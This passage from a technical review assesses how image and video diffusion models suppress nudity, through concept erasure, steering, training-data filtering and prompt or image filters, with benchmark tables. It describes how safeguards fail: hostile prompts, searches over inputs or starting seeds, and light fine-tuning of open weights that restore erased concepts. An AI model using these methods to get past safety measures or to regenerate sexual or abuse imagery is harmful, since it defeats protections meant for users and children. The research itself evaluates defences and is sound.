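Farashah and colleagues also found erasure harder on a newer model. They used three sets of prompts that other researchers had designed to elicit nudity despite safeguards. Their edited text encoder reduced the average rate of nude images from 92.6% to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 42.8% to 7.5% on version 3.5. The effectiveness of DES, another method that retrains the text encoder, dropped more between versions. It eliminated about 99% of the older model's nude images but only 42% of the newer one's, leaving a rate of 24.9%. SAFREE's steering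 left a similar rate on the newer model, 25.1%.

There is less evidence for FLUX. After CeFlune erased six concepts from FLUX, one at a time, detectors found no sign of the erased concept in 93% of images on average, but only one of the six was nudity. Farashah and colleagues report that the encoders they trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 reduced nudity in FLUX on all three prompt sets.

### Video

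A video generator has to keep nudity out of every frame. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, tested several methods on Wan2.2, an open video model, and used NudeNet to count the frames with nudity. Without intervention, 67.3% of frames contained nudity. Negative prompts reduced this to 55.5%, SAFREE to 48.7%, and T2VUnlearning, which retrains the weights, to 18.6%. Their own method, CLEAR, reduced it to 11.1%. CLEAR is a form of steering, because it leaves the video model's weights unchanged and subtracts the concept from one layer of the text encoder while the model is running.

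These figures are shares of frames. If 11.1% of frames contain nudity and all the videos are the same length, at least 11.1% of the videos contain some. The share of videos could be much higher if many have only a few such frames.

The strength of CLEAR's correction greatly affects both how much nudity appears and the rest of the video. Xie and colleagues gave each video a higher score the more closely it matched its prompt.

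| Correction strength | Frames with nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| 8 | 28.4% | 0.194 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 0.175 |
| 12 | 3.2% | 0.093 |

Some loss is unavoidable when a prompt asks for nudity, because a successful correction removes part of what the prompt describes. But T2VUnlearning removed nearly as much nudity as CLEAR did at strength 10 and kept a match of 0.217, so CLEAR's drop to 0.093 at strength 12 probably means it was also removing other things. Xie and colleagues recommend a strength of 10.

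On a smaller video model, CogVideoX-2B, the methods ranked similarly but the gaps were narrower. The share of frames with nudity fell from 56.1% to 35.2% with SAFREE, 19.6% with T2VUnlearning and 14.6% with CLEAR. T2VUnlearning lowered image quality from 0.467 to 0.380 on an automatic scale, while CLEAR barely changed it.

### What counts as nudity?

NudeNet gives each body part it detects a confidence score between 0 and 1, and researchers ignore detections below a threshold they choose. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* shows how much this choice matters. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) ran the I2P prompts through four edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the images with any exposed body part at four thresholds.

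| Method | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 13.84% | 9.27% | 4.74% | 1.68% |
| UCE | 6.87% | 3.42% | 0.68% | 0.21% |
| ESD | 5.32% | 2.36% | 0.74% | 0.23% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 3.64% | 1.70% | 0.40% | 0.06% |

The number of nudes counted in the same set of ESD images drops from about 250 at the lowest threshold to 11 at the highest. ESD beats UCE at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but falls behind by about three images at 0.7. Reporting only a high threshold can make almost any method look nearly perfect. The unedited model scored 16.7% at a threshold of 0.3, so a fair comparison between edited and unedited models uses the same threshold for both.

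Studies use different thresholds. Li, Liu and colleagues used 0.45. Farashah and colleagues followed earlier work in using 0.6 for two of their prompt sets and 0.45 for the third, then averaged the three results. The average is fair for ranking methods within their study, since they tested every method at the same thresholds, but it can't be compared with figures from other studies.

The choice of body parts matters just as much. Li, Liu and colleagues counted an image as nude if NudeNet found any of nine exposed parts, including feet, bellies, armpits and male chests. By this definition, a man in swimming trunks or a fully dressed woman without shoes counts as nude. This may help explain why the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced nude images by only 44% in their test, compared with 97% in that of Chen and colleagues. Steering often puts clothes on a nude figure, but a figure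 in a bikini still counts as nude because its belly is bare. The two studies also used different prompts, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

If a detector's definition of nudity is broad enough to include bare feet, a method can score better by removing them from ordinary pictures. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduced feet, armpits and bellies. Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting reduced the first group by 12 percentage points more than the second, and AdvUnlearn by 10 points more. ESD-u reduced both about equally. SalUn reduced the second group by 6 points more than the first, apparently because its training had taught the model to associate the whole body with nudity.

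NudeNet also makes errors at any setting. Chen and colleagues tested it on 8,015 images labelled by three people, and it matched the majority label on 81.8%. Only 16% of the images contained nudity, so a program that never flagged anything would have matched on 84%. NudeNet is still useful, since such a program would never find a nude image. But when only a few percent of an erased model's images are flagged, detector errors may account for a large share of those flags.

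### Does erasing "nudity" leave related concepts behind?

Unlike a blocklist, erasure should also cover related words, but its effect can be uneven. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the noise estimates of the original model with those of a copy from which ESD had erased "nudity", prompting both with "nudity" and four related words. The estimates differed greatly for "nudity" and its closest synonym, but hardly at all for the other three words.

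Results from generated images agree with those from noise estimates. Li, Li and colleagues also used prompts that had all produced nudity in the original model. The ESD model still produced nudity for 20.4% of them, even without an attack. They argue that a single word may lie far from the centre of a group of related meanings, so an edit aimed at that word misses part of the group. When they replaced ESD's usual target with one that an algorithm had moved toward the centre, the failure rate fell to 6.4%.

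Chen and colleagues tested negative prompts, without editing the model's weights, and found that a broad word suppresses narrower ones better than the reverse. Steering away from "nudity" removed all the unsafe images from prompts about nudity and 60% of those from prompts about a narrower anatomical term. Steering away from the anatomical term removed only 15% of the unsafe images from prompts about nudity. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about 20 images per word, so small differences are unreliable.

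Erasure therefore has the same synonym problem as a blocklist, but in a milder form. A blocklist does nothing about words it omits, whereas erasure usually suppresses some of the sexual content prompted by words missing from its target. The developer has to generate images to find out how much.

Naming more words in the erasure target can weaken erasure. When Chen and colleagues replaced "nudity" with their four-word target, UCE's reduction of nudity on I2P rose from 49% to 65%, but ESD-u's fell from 72% to 64% and AdvUnlearn's from 82% to 72%. Adding an entry to a blocklist never stops the other entries from working, but erasure targets can interfere with one another because they all change the same weights.

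Erasing unrelated concepts at the same time can also make nudity erasure less effective. With CeFlune, 94% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images were free of nudity when nudity was the only target, but this fell to 65% when Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes were erased too. A developer who wants to remove nudity along with dozens of artists and trademarks can't rely on results from erasing nudity alone.

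Erasure sometimes removes a typical detail but leaves the object, as with the churches that lost only their crosses. The equivalent for nudity would be a model that stops drawing the most typical nude figure but still draws less typical ones. The 134 images that ESD left in its first test could include such cases, but the count alone doesn't show what the images had in common.

### Damage to other objects

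ESD's good FID and CLIP scores were measured on a model with nudity erased. Gandikota and colleagues ran a more revealing test on ordinary objects, using ESD-u to make ten models, each with a different object erased. They generated 500 images of each of the ten objects with every model, then used a classifier to identify the objects. The table shows results for four of the models and the average for all ten.

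| Erased object | Erased object recognised: before | After | Other nine recognised: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 5.8% | 76.1% | 65.6% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

On average, recognition of the other objects fell by 15 percentage points. Removing the French horn, the most complete erasure of the ten, did the most damage. Removing the church did the least damage and was the least successful. But removing golf balls was almost completely successful and did less than half as much damage as removing the French horn.

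Erasing several objects at once does more harm. Bui and colleagues removed five of the same ten objects together and tested how often the classifier recognised the other five. It had recognised them in 78.0% of pictures before erasure, compared with 23.4% after UCE, 41.2% after ESD and 55.2% after Bui and colleagues' own method. UCE removed its targets perfectly. These are small sets of easily recognised objects, and the damage to other objects may be smaller or larger.

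Methods that better resist hostile prompts also tend to reduce output quality more. Among the edited models that Chen and colleagues tested for nudity, AdvUnlearn and MACE resisted hostile prompts best but matched ordinary captions worst. Their CLIP scores were 24.1 and 23.9, while the other 11 methods scored between 25.2 and 26.3. The damage from MACE became severe when it erased nudity, violence and horror together. Its CLIP score fell to 16.4, and its FID worsened from 21 to 51.

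### Damage to pictures of people

Nudity appears in pictures of people, so erasing it should affect those pictures more than others. To test this, Bui and colleagues generated 200 pictures for each of a range of words, before and after erasure, and measured how much worse the pictures matched the words. Erasing "nudity" clearly worsened the match for "women", "men" and "person" but had little effect on "garbage truck" and "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" worsened the match for "car", "bus" and "boat" but not for "women".

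Pictures for "a photo" and for an empty prompt hardly changed either. Developers often use such neutral prompts to preserve a model's other abilities during erasure, but preserving a prompt that the edit barely affects does little to protect the words it does affect. Bui and colleagues found that preserving "person" protected the model much better when they erased nudity. At each training step, their method searches for the concept that the edit is changing most and penalises further changes to it.

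The resulting model also removed more of the breasts and genitals than ESD or UCE did, but left more bare feet. Bui and colleagues explain this with CLIP's word-similarity scores. "Person" is closer to "feet" (0.566) than to "female breast" (0.491), so protecting "person" also protects feet. In principle, a developer could protect swimwear, breastfeeding or sport in the same way, if the model represents them separately enough from nudity.

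Women may bear more of the damage than men. NudeNet found female breasts in more than 320 of the original model's 4,703 I2P images, more than any other body part. ESD trains on images that the model generates for "nudity", so if those images also show mostly women, the edit will learn mostly from women's bodies. This mechanism is plausible but unmeasured. Bui and colleagues found harm to both "women" and "men".

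The evidence of a gender effect is clearer for data filtering. OpenAI gives two possible reasons why its broad filters for sexual images removed so many pictures of women. Public image collections may contain more sexualised pictures of women than of men, in which case even an accurate filter removes more pictures of women. The filters may also have learned a bias that made them flag non-sexual pictures of women.

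The narrower filters for DALL·E 3 reduced the bias and left more pictures to train on, though OpenAI doesn't say how much the share of women changed. Like Bui and colleagues, OpenAI defined the unwanted material more narrowly so that ordinary pictures of people would survive. As a result, the model saw more suggestive images in training, and OpenAI relied on its other safeguards to catch what the model then produced.

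An erased model can also stop producing forbidden pictures because it no longer draws people properly. When Farashah and colleagues erased celebrities' faces, they found that some competing methods scored well partly because their models no longer produced a face at all. A detector that checks only for the forbidden content counts such a picture as a success. The same could happen with nudity, because a distorted body or an empty room contains no exposed skin.

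### Medical pictures and art

Erasing nudity obviously damages a model's ability to generate medical images, but none of these studies measured how much. Whether this loss counts as damage depends on what the developer wants to remove. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3, it listed nudity in a medical context among the outputs that broke its rules, so under those rules a model that couldn't produce such images would be working as intended.

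Erasing one artist's style can damage other artists' styles. Li, Liu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then requested pictures in the styles of Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol. A classifier failed to recognise the requested style in 6.2% of the original model's pictures. After erasure, it failed in 12.8% with UCE, 22.8% with CeFlune, 27.2% with AdvUnlearn and 37.0% with ESD. Most methods barely affected ordinary objects such as apples and bicycles, so the damage was concentrated in the neighbouring styles.

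If the same is true of nudity, erasing it is most likely to damage images of similar subjects, such as figure studies, classical sculpture and dancers in close-fitting clothes. Testing those subjects would require human judges as well as a detector, because Chen and colleagues found that people and classifiers can disagree about abstract and artistic images.

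## Does erasure hold when users have the model's weights?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without a blocklist, so they don't need synonyms to get around it. *HOSE* (2026), which presents an erasure method, describes external filters as "surface-level patches".

The strongest argument for erasure is that users can't leave it out the way they can a blocklist, and Gandikota and colleagues considered an erased model's weights "safe to distribute". However, a user who holds the weights can give the model inputs other than text and train it further, both of which a hosted service normally prevents. In 2023, Pham and colleagues left the weights unchanged and still recovered concepts that seven methods had supposedly erased.

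### Removing a concept or unlinking its name

Suppose a model with "dog" erased draws an empty garden when a user asks for a dog. It may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or the word may no longer lead it to draw one. The picture doesn't show which, because a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first possibility destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. Two of ESD's creators, Gandikota and Bau, co-wrote the paper.

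The researchers erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and tested in several ways for traces of each. In one test, a program searched for inputs that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model began a picture of the concept and the erased model finished it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept.

| Method | Prompt with its name | After an input search | Finishing the original's picture | Unrelated concepts |
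|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the concept, but they differ on the other tests. UCE, ESD-x and RECE (which repeats UCE's calculation to catch what it missed) edit cross-attention, so it makes sense that they mostly break the link between a name and a picture. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, comes closest to removing the concept. The methods that left the fewest traces of the concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

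The finishing test is useful for diagnosis but isn't a realistic threat, since anyone who has the original model doesn't need the erased one. The test also shows that the two categories aren't clearly separate. STEREO, which trains against inputs found by searching, resisted a further search but still completed about a fifth of the pictures.

Lu and colleagues also gradually increased the strength of the erasure and looked at what replaced the concept. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the model tended to settle on one similar substitute, as if the prompt still steered it toward the concept but it could no longer produce it. ESD's replacements were more varied and resembled images generated without a prompt, which suggests that the prompt no longer steered the model toward the concept.

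*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tests erasure using the random numbers from which a model starts a picture. If a model had truly lost a concept, no likely set of starting numbers should lead to a good picture of it. The paper finds that such sets still exist across many erasure methods and categories, and concludes that earlier methods had disrupted only the path from text to the concept.

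Erased content can also return for ordinary users, because a generator normally starts each picture from new random numbers. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) examined prompts that had produced no forbidden content with a benchmark's fixed starting numbers. Changing only those numbers brought the forbidden content back in up to 55% of generations. A model that passes the benchmark can therefore still produce this content when someone runs the same prompt again.

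Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, and they left broad ideas such as violence to later work. The ranking could differ for a concept that appears in so many kinds of picture. But a developer can't assume a model has lost the ability to draw nudity just because it no longer responds to the word.

### When harmless training brings a concept back

People often train open models further so that they can draw a particular pet, fictional character or style. This changes some of the weights that erasure changed. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training could undo erasure by accident. In one task they erased 100 celebrities, then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds, then trained it on other objects. Their "unsafe" task covered violence, hate, self-harm and harassment, but not sexual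 content. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after the extra training, for four of the seven methods they tested.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
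| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects almost disappeared, even though none of the new training pictures showed them. UCE's erasure barely changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues think UCE may be more stable because it directly calculates a mapping from a name to a more general concept. But UCE had left so much unsafe content in place that less could return.

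UCE's erasure is stable, but it can still be undone deliberately. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), light retraining intended to reactivate erased objects restored them with high visual fidelity in models edited with UCE as well as ESD.

After the extra training, some erased concepts returned even when users hadn't prompted for them. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane could produce one of the erased cars. Four of the seven methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one of the object tasks.

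A small example shows how unrelated training can have this effect. Suppose a model has two weights, and erasure has set the one for the forgotten concept to 0. If harmless training moves the weights in the direction (0.1, 0.995), every unit of movement adds 0.1 to the erased weight. Only movement in the direction (0, 1) would keep it at 0. Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed this overlap between harmless training and the erased concept mathematically, and argue that some return is inevitable wherever the overlap exists. Their proof concerns a simple linear model, so it offers a plausible cause but doesn't predict how much nudity would return in Stable Diffusion.

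Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, tested whether erasure of sexual content survives further training. They trained erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmless images, including characters and artistic styles, from the DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB collections. They then generated images from I2P's sexual prompts and counted nudity with NudeNet, averaging three runs. The last row shows their own method, ResAlign.

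| Model | Before extra training | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.0% | not reported | not reported |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn was among the best methods against hostile prompts in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, but here training on DiffusionDB brought its rate back to 83% of the unedited model's. A method that withstands hostile prompts can evidently still be undone by further training. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a similar weakness in methods designed to withstand hostile inputs, though the retraining there was malicious.

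Other harmless training has had much smaller effects. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, trained 11 erased models on everyday photographs from COCO and gave each a robustness score:

R = 1 ÷ (1 + e^Δ)

Δ is the change in the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers violence as well as nudity. R is 0.5 if training changes nothing and higher if the model becomes safer. After full retraining on COCO, R was 0.684 for ESD, 0.980 for RECE and 0.159 for AdvUnlearn. Solving Alam and colleagues' formula for Δ shows that harmfulness fell by about 0.8 points for ESD and rose by about 1.7 for AdvUnlearn. The AdvUnlearn rise is far smaller than the change Li, Gu and colleagues measured, though Alam and colleagues describe it as a severe collapse.

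The choice of training data probably explains part of the difference. When Alam and colleagues used captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, ESD became less safe, with its average score falling to 0.291. The two teams also used different test prompts and measures of harm, so their results don't show which images or captions are most likely to bring nudity back.

A developer who checked only whether the pictures looked better could easily miss the problem and conclude that the training had gone well. In the COCO test, FID improved for all 11 models and the CLIP score stayed the same or rose.

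### Preparing a model for retraining

Most erasure methods reduce the unwanted content in the model as it stands. ResAlign also tries to reduce what would return later. During erasure, the program makes a copy of the model, trains the copy on other images, and measures how much of the unwanted ability comes back. It then adjusts the original to make that return smaller. The program minimises

H(θ) + α × D(θ) + β × [H(θ′) − H(θ)].

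θ stands for the erased model's weights and θ′ for the copy's weights after the simulated training. H is high when a model is good at denoising sexual images, and D measures how far its response to ordinary prompts has moved from the original model's. The developer chooses α and β. Rearranging the formula gives

(1 − β) × H(θ) + β × H(θ′) + α × D(θ),

so β determines how much the program cares about the model's state after retraining compared with its state now.

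Simulating one fixed kind of training isn't enough, because people will train the model in ways its developer didn't anticipate. Without any simulation, 22.7% of test images contained nudity after training on DreamBench++. Simulating one kind of training reduced this only to 18.3%. Varying the images in the simulations reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the training method as well reduced it to 1.9%.

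Li, Gu and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. Ordinary erasure may leave the weights at a point where a small change in almost any direction restores much of the lost ability. ResAlign steers the weights towards flatter regions, where the same change restores less. The quality of ordinary pictures fell modestly, with FID rising from 16.90 to 18.18. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, where nudity rose from 3.3% before extra training to at most 5.9% afterwards.

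ResAlign is much less reliable when the new training images include sexual ones. It still did better than the other methods, but its nudity rate rose as their share increased. Li, Gu and colleagues say that perfect resistance may be impossible, since a user can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new. Developers can't rule out that kind of training because, as *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out, people who hold the weights can choose their own data and methods.

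### Can a developer leave the concept out from the start?

Filtering the training data appears to avoid the problem of unlinking, because a model can't retain a concept it never learned, but finding every relevant image is difficult. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied this difficulty in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

Removing known abuse images from a dataset isn't enough, because a generator can combine subjects that it learned separately. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing all images of children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding images of children. The best combined a model that examines pictures and captions with a list of 556 words and spellings, matched even inside longer words. It caught 93.9% of the images of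 children but also flagged 35% of the images without children. The best detector that used only the picture caught 87.9% and wrongly flagged 10.9%.

Modern datasets are so large that a filter that misses 6.1% of images showing children would still leave many in. If 7% of a billion images show children, about 4.3 million of them would remain.

To find out what models can still generate when those images remain in the training data, Creţu and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on two datasets. One model in each pair was trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, with everything else kept as similar as possible. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but 12 attempts or fewer still gave a 95% chance of at least one success. The children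 generated by the filtered models also looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Further training on images of children removed nearly all the added difficulty and more than half of the age difference.

Better detection of unwanted training images wouldn't solve the problem for open weights, because even a perfectly filtered model, with no hidden memory of a concept to recover, can learn it from new pictures. To imitate a perfect filter, researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained. None of their prompts made the model draw it. After further training on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, a combination the model hadn't been shown.

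Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering of child images offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". Their experiments were limited to adding glasses, which is much simpler than adding sexual content, and to models smaller in scope than commercial ones. They expect larger datasets to make filtering less effective, because more images would slip through. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a hosted service can combine it with checks on prompts and pictures.

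Filtering also has side effects. In both datasets, women generated from the prompt "mother" looked older after filtering, and in one dataset the model became worse at drawing playgrounds. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but introduced others.

### Is it worth raising the cost?

Erasure is not permanent, contrary to ESD's claim, but it is harder to undo than a blocklist. A user can leave out a blocklist with no effort, but needs suitable images, computing power and some skill to restore an erased concept. Li, Gu and colleagues argue that making restoration harder is worthwhile even if a determined user eventually succeeds. They also point out that most people who retrain a model aren't trying to restore erased concepts. Someone who only wants to add a drawing style benefits if unwanted nudity stays at 7% instead of returning to 30%.

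Publishing the weights weakens the argument that erasure helps because undoing it takes effort. Once one person has restored the concept and shared the result, others can download that version. On a hosted service, the operator can keep everyone on the protected model and fix a weakness when someone finds it.

A small barrier may be enough to stop a casual user who would otherwise generate adult nudity. Creţu and colleagues doubt that it would deter people who make sexual images of children, since they already break the law, may share the costs, and may have plenty of time. The team thinks that for an open model to be secure against these people, adapting it should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch.

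## Which stops more on the same prompts: word lists, learned filters or erasure?

A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can use a word list, a learned filter, an erased model or all three, so it needs to know how much each one stops on the same prompts. In one direct test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word list and a learned text filter each let through only 1% to 2% of clear requests for explicit pornography. Only one of nine methods that act inside the generator came close to that rate. But the prompts suited word matching unusually well, and in another study the same text filter did little better than chance.

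### A word list that compares meanings

Liu and colleagues designed Latent Guard to keep a list that moderators can edit, but to match meanings instead of letters. It adds a small network that takes the text encoder's output for a prompt p and a listed concept c, and produces two vectors (lists of numbers that can be treated as directions). The vector h(c) represents the concept, and h(p, c) represents the prompt in relation to that concept. Cross-attention in the network gives more weight to the relevant words, so for the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", it should rely mostly on "murdered".

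The filter blocks a prompt if

1 − cos(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ for at least one concept c on the list.

The left side is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The operator chooses the threshold, γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the concept's vector is (1, 0). A prompt with the vector (0.8, 0.6) is at a distance of 0.2, so the filter blocks it. A prompt with the vector (0.28, 0.96) is at a distance of 0.72 and passes.

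Liu and colleagues trained the added network on unsafe prompts and safe versions of them, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moves each unsafe prompt closer to its concept and moves the safe prompts, and unsafe prompts about other concepts, further away. Without the safe versions, the AUC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. AUC is the probability that a filter rates a random unsafe prompt as riskier than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

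A moderator can add a concept by running its name through the encoder, without retraining. The CoPro results support this, because Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts that were not in its training data as on the 578 that were. The table gives the share of prompts that each filter correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Filter | 578 concepts, exact word | 578 concepts, synonym | 145 new concepts, exact word | 145 new concepts, synonym |
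|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.746 | 0.757 |

The word list beat Latent Guard on the exact words of the 145 new concepts, scoring 0.895, but fell to about chance on synonyms. The safe prompts and the threshold stayed the same, so the scores imply that switching from exact words to synonyms lowered the catch rate on the 578 concepts by about 8 percentage points for Latent Guard and 51 for the word list.

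The list still limits what Latent Guard can find. On unsafe prompts from an earlier study, its accuracy fell from 0.794 with the full list to 0.548 with a tenth of the list. Latent Guard can also block many harmless prompts. An accuracy of 0.868 means that the share of unsafe prompts it blocked was 74 points higher than the share of safe ones, so it could have blocked as many as 26% of the safe prompts. Those were near copies of unsafe prompts, so it would probably block a smaller share of everyday prompts by mistake.

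### Classifiers that read the whole request

A language-model classifier uses the operator's written instructions to judge whether a prompt is unsafe, so it needs no list of concepts. The one in the table had 7 billion weights and took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard added 1.3 million weights and took about a thousandth of a second with a list of 578 concepts.

The language model did worse than the word list on the exact words of the 578 concepts (0.747 against 0.805), but synonyms did not reduce its accuracy. It also scored 0.867 on prompts that a program had altered to get past filters, ahead of Latent Guard's 0.829. The language model was small by current standards, so its scores are a poor guide to the classifiers that large services run today.

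The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the model. Zhang and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion weights to recognise 14 kinds of risky picture. It was right 71.0% of the time when the instructions gave a general definition of each category, and 91.8% when they described what specifically to look for. For explicit pornography, it was right 97.4% of the time with the general definition and 95.2% with the specific description. The gains came mostly from categories such as illegal trade, where a picture of two people exchanging a bag may or may not show a crime.

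Even a good text filter checks only the prompt, but the picture also depends on the random numbers from which generation starts. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) point out in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* that the same prompt can produce a safe picture from one set of starting numbers and an unsafe one from another. A text filter gives the same result in both cases, and an image filter can't be applied until the picture is finished.

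### Judging a picture before it is finished

In-generation detection avoids most of that wait. At each denoising step, the unfinished picture z is a mixture of the eventual picture x and noise ε:

z = a·x + b·ε

Since a and b are known and the network estimates ε, rearranging the formula gives an early estimate of the finished picture, (z − b·ε) ÷ a. For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.8, one number in the unfinished picture is 0.70 and the network estimates its noise at 0.50, the finished value should be about (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 0.6 = 0.50. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relationship to check for sexual content partway through generation.

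The content of a picture is settled early in generation. Liu, Zhang and Long started a picture with a prompt for a bloody bathroom scene and switched to one about a dog on grass after the first step, but the finished picture still contained blood.

The method in *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) feeds the noise estimate at step 5 of 50 to a small five-layer classifier and stops generation if the classifier flags the estimate as unsafe. Wukong, the detector from Liu, Zhang and Long, instead uses the generator's cross-attention to measure how strongly each region of the unfinished picture matches words for seven kinds of harm, including "sexual". It reuses the generator's weights, which makes it efficient but ties it to one model.

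Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed *FlowGuard* as one detector for many generators. They found that image classifiers trained on finished pictures do little better than chance on noisy ones. FlowGuard therefore makes a rough preview of the unfinished picture, using a simple linear formula in place of the generator's slow decoder, and blurs it to suppress the noise. An image classifier, trained first on clear pictures and then on noisier ones, classifies the blurred preview. The researchers used the same classifier for all nine generators they tested, but each generator needs its own formula, which they could fit with only 100 examples. The formula cut decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 seconds.

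### Filters and erasure on the same prompts

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues tested filters as well as methods that act inside the generator, using the same prompts, base model (Stable Diffusion 1.4) and automatic judge for both. The first table gives each filter's risk ratio, which is the share of prompts that yielded at least one risky picture. "Borderline" covers suggestive poses and clothing without nudity.

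| Filter | Explicit pornography | Borderline pornography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.923 |
| Word list | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Learned text filter | 0.013 | 0.073 |
| Image filter for sexual content | 0.172 | 0.109 |
| Q16, an image filter for offensive content | 0.834 | 0.837 |
| All four together | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The second table covers explicit pornography only. Its FID scores compare each protected model's pictures with the original model's on 3,000 ordinary captions, so they measure how much the safeguard changed the pictures. They can't be compared with FID scores measured against real photographs. The original model's CLIP score was 30.97.

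| Method | Risk ratio | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: negative prompt | 0.859 | 15.82 | 29.83 |
| Steering: Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.874 | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| Steering: SAFREE | 0.879 | 17.58 | 29.99 |
| Changed weights: UCE | 0.618 | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| Changed weights: RECE | 0.399 | 23.05 | 28.35 |
| Changed weights: SPEED | 0.670 | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| Changed weights: SafetyDPO | 0.460 | 15.82 | 30.00 |
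| Changed weights: MACE | 0.190 | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| Changed weights: TRCE | 0.032 | 12.11 | 30.48 |

Steering barely helped against such clear requests. Among the methods that change the weights, TRCE suppressed the most pornography and changed ordinary pictures the least. MACE came second, but its risk ratio was still about nine times that of the word list, and it did by far the most damage to ordinary pictures. TRCE and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* share several creators, so an independent test would be more convincing.

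The erasure methods had a harder task than removing nudity alone. Each had to suppress pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities at once, and most worked from ten keywords per category. Erasure targets can interfere with one another, unlike blocklist entries, so the table probably understates how well erasure works for a service that only needs to suppress nudity.

The scoring also favours filters that check the text, because a blocked prompt produces no pictures for the judge to flag wrongly. An erased model produces two pictures for every prompt, and a false alarm on either counts as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pictures, a perfect erasure method would still have a risk ratio of 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, which is higher than TRCE's. Image filters are at a similar disadvantage because they have to catch both pictures. The image filter's 0.172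 corresponds to missing about 9% of individual pictures, if its mistakes are independent.

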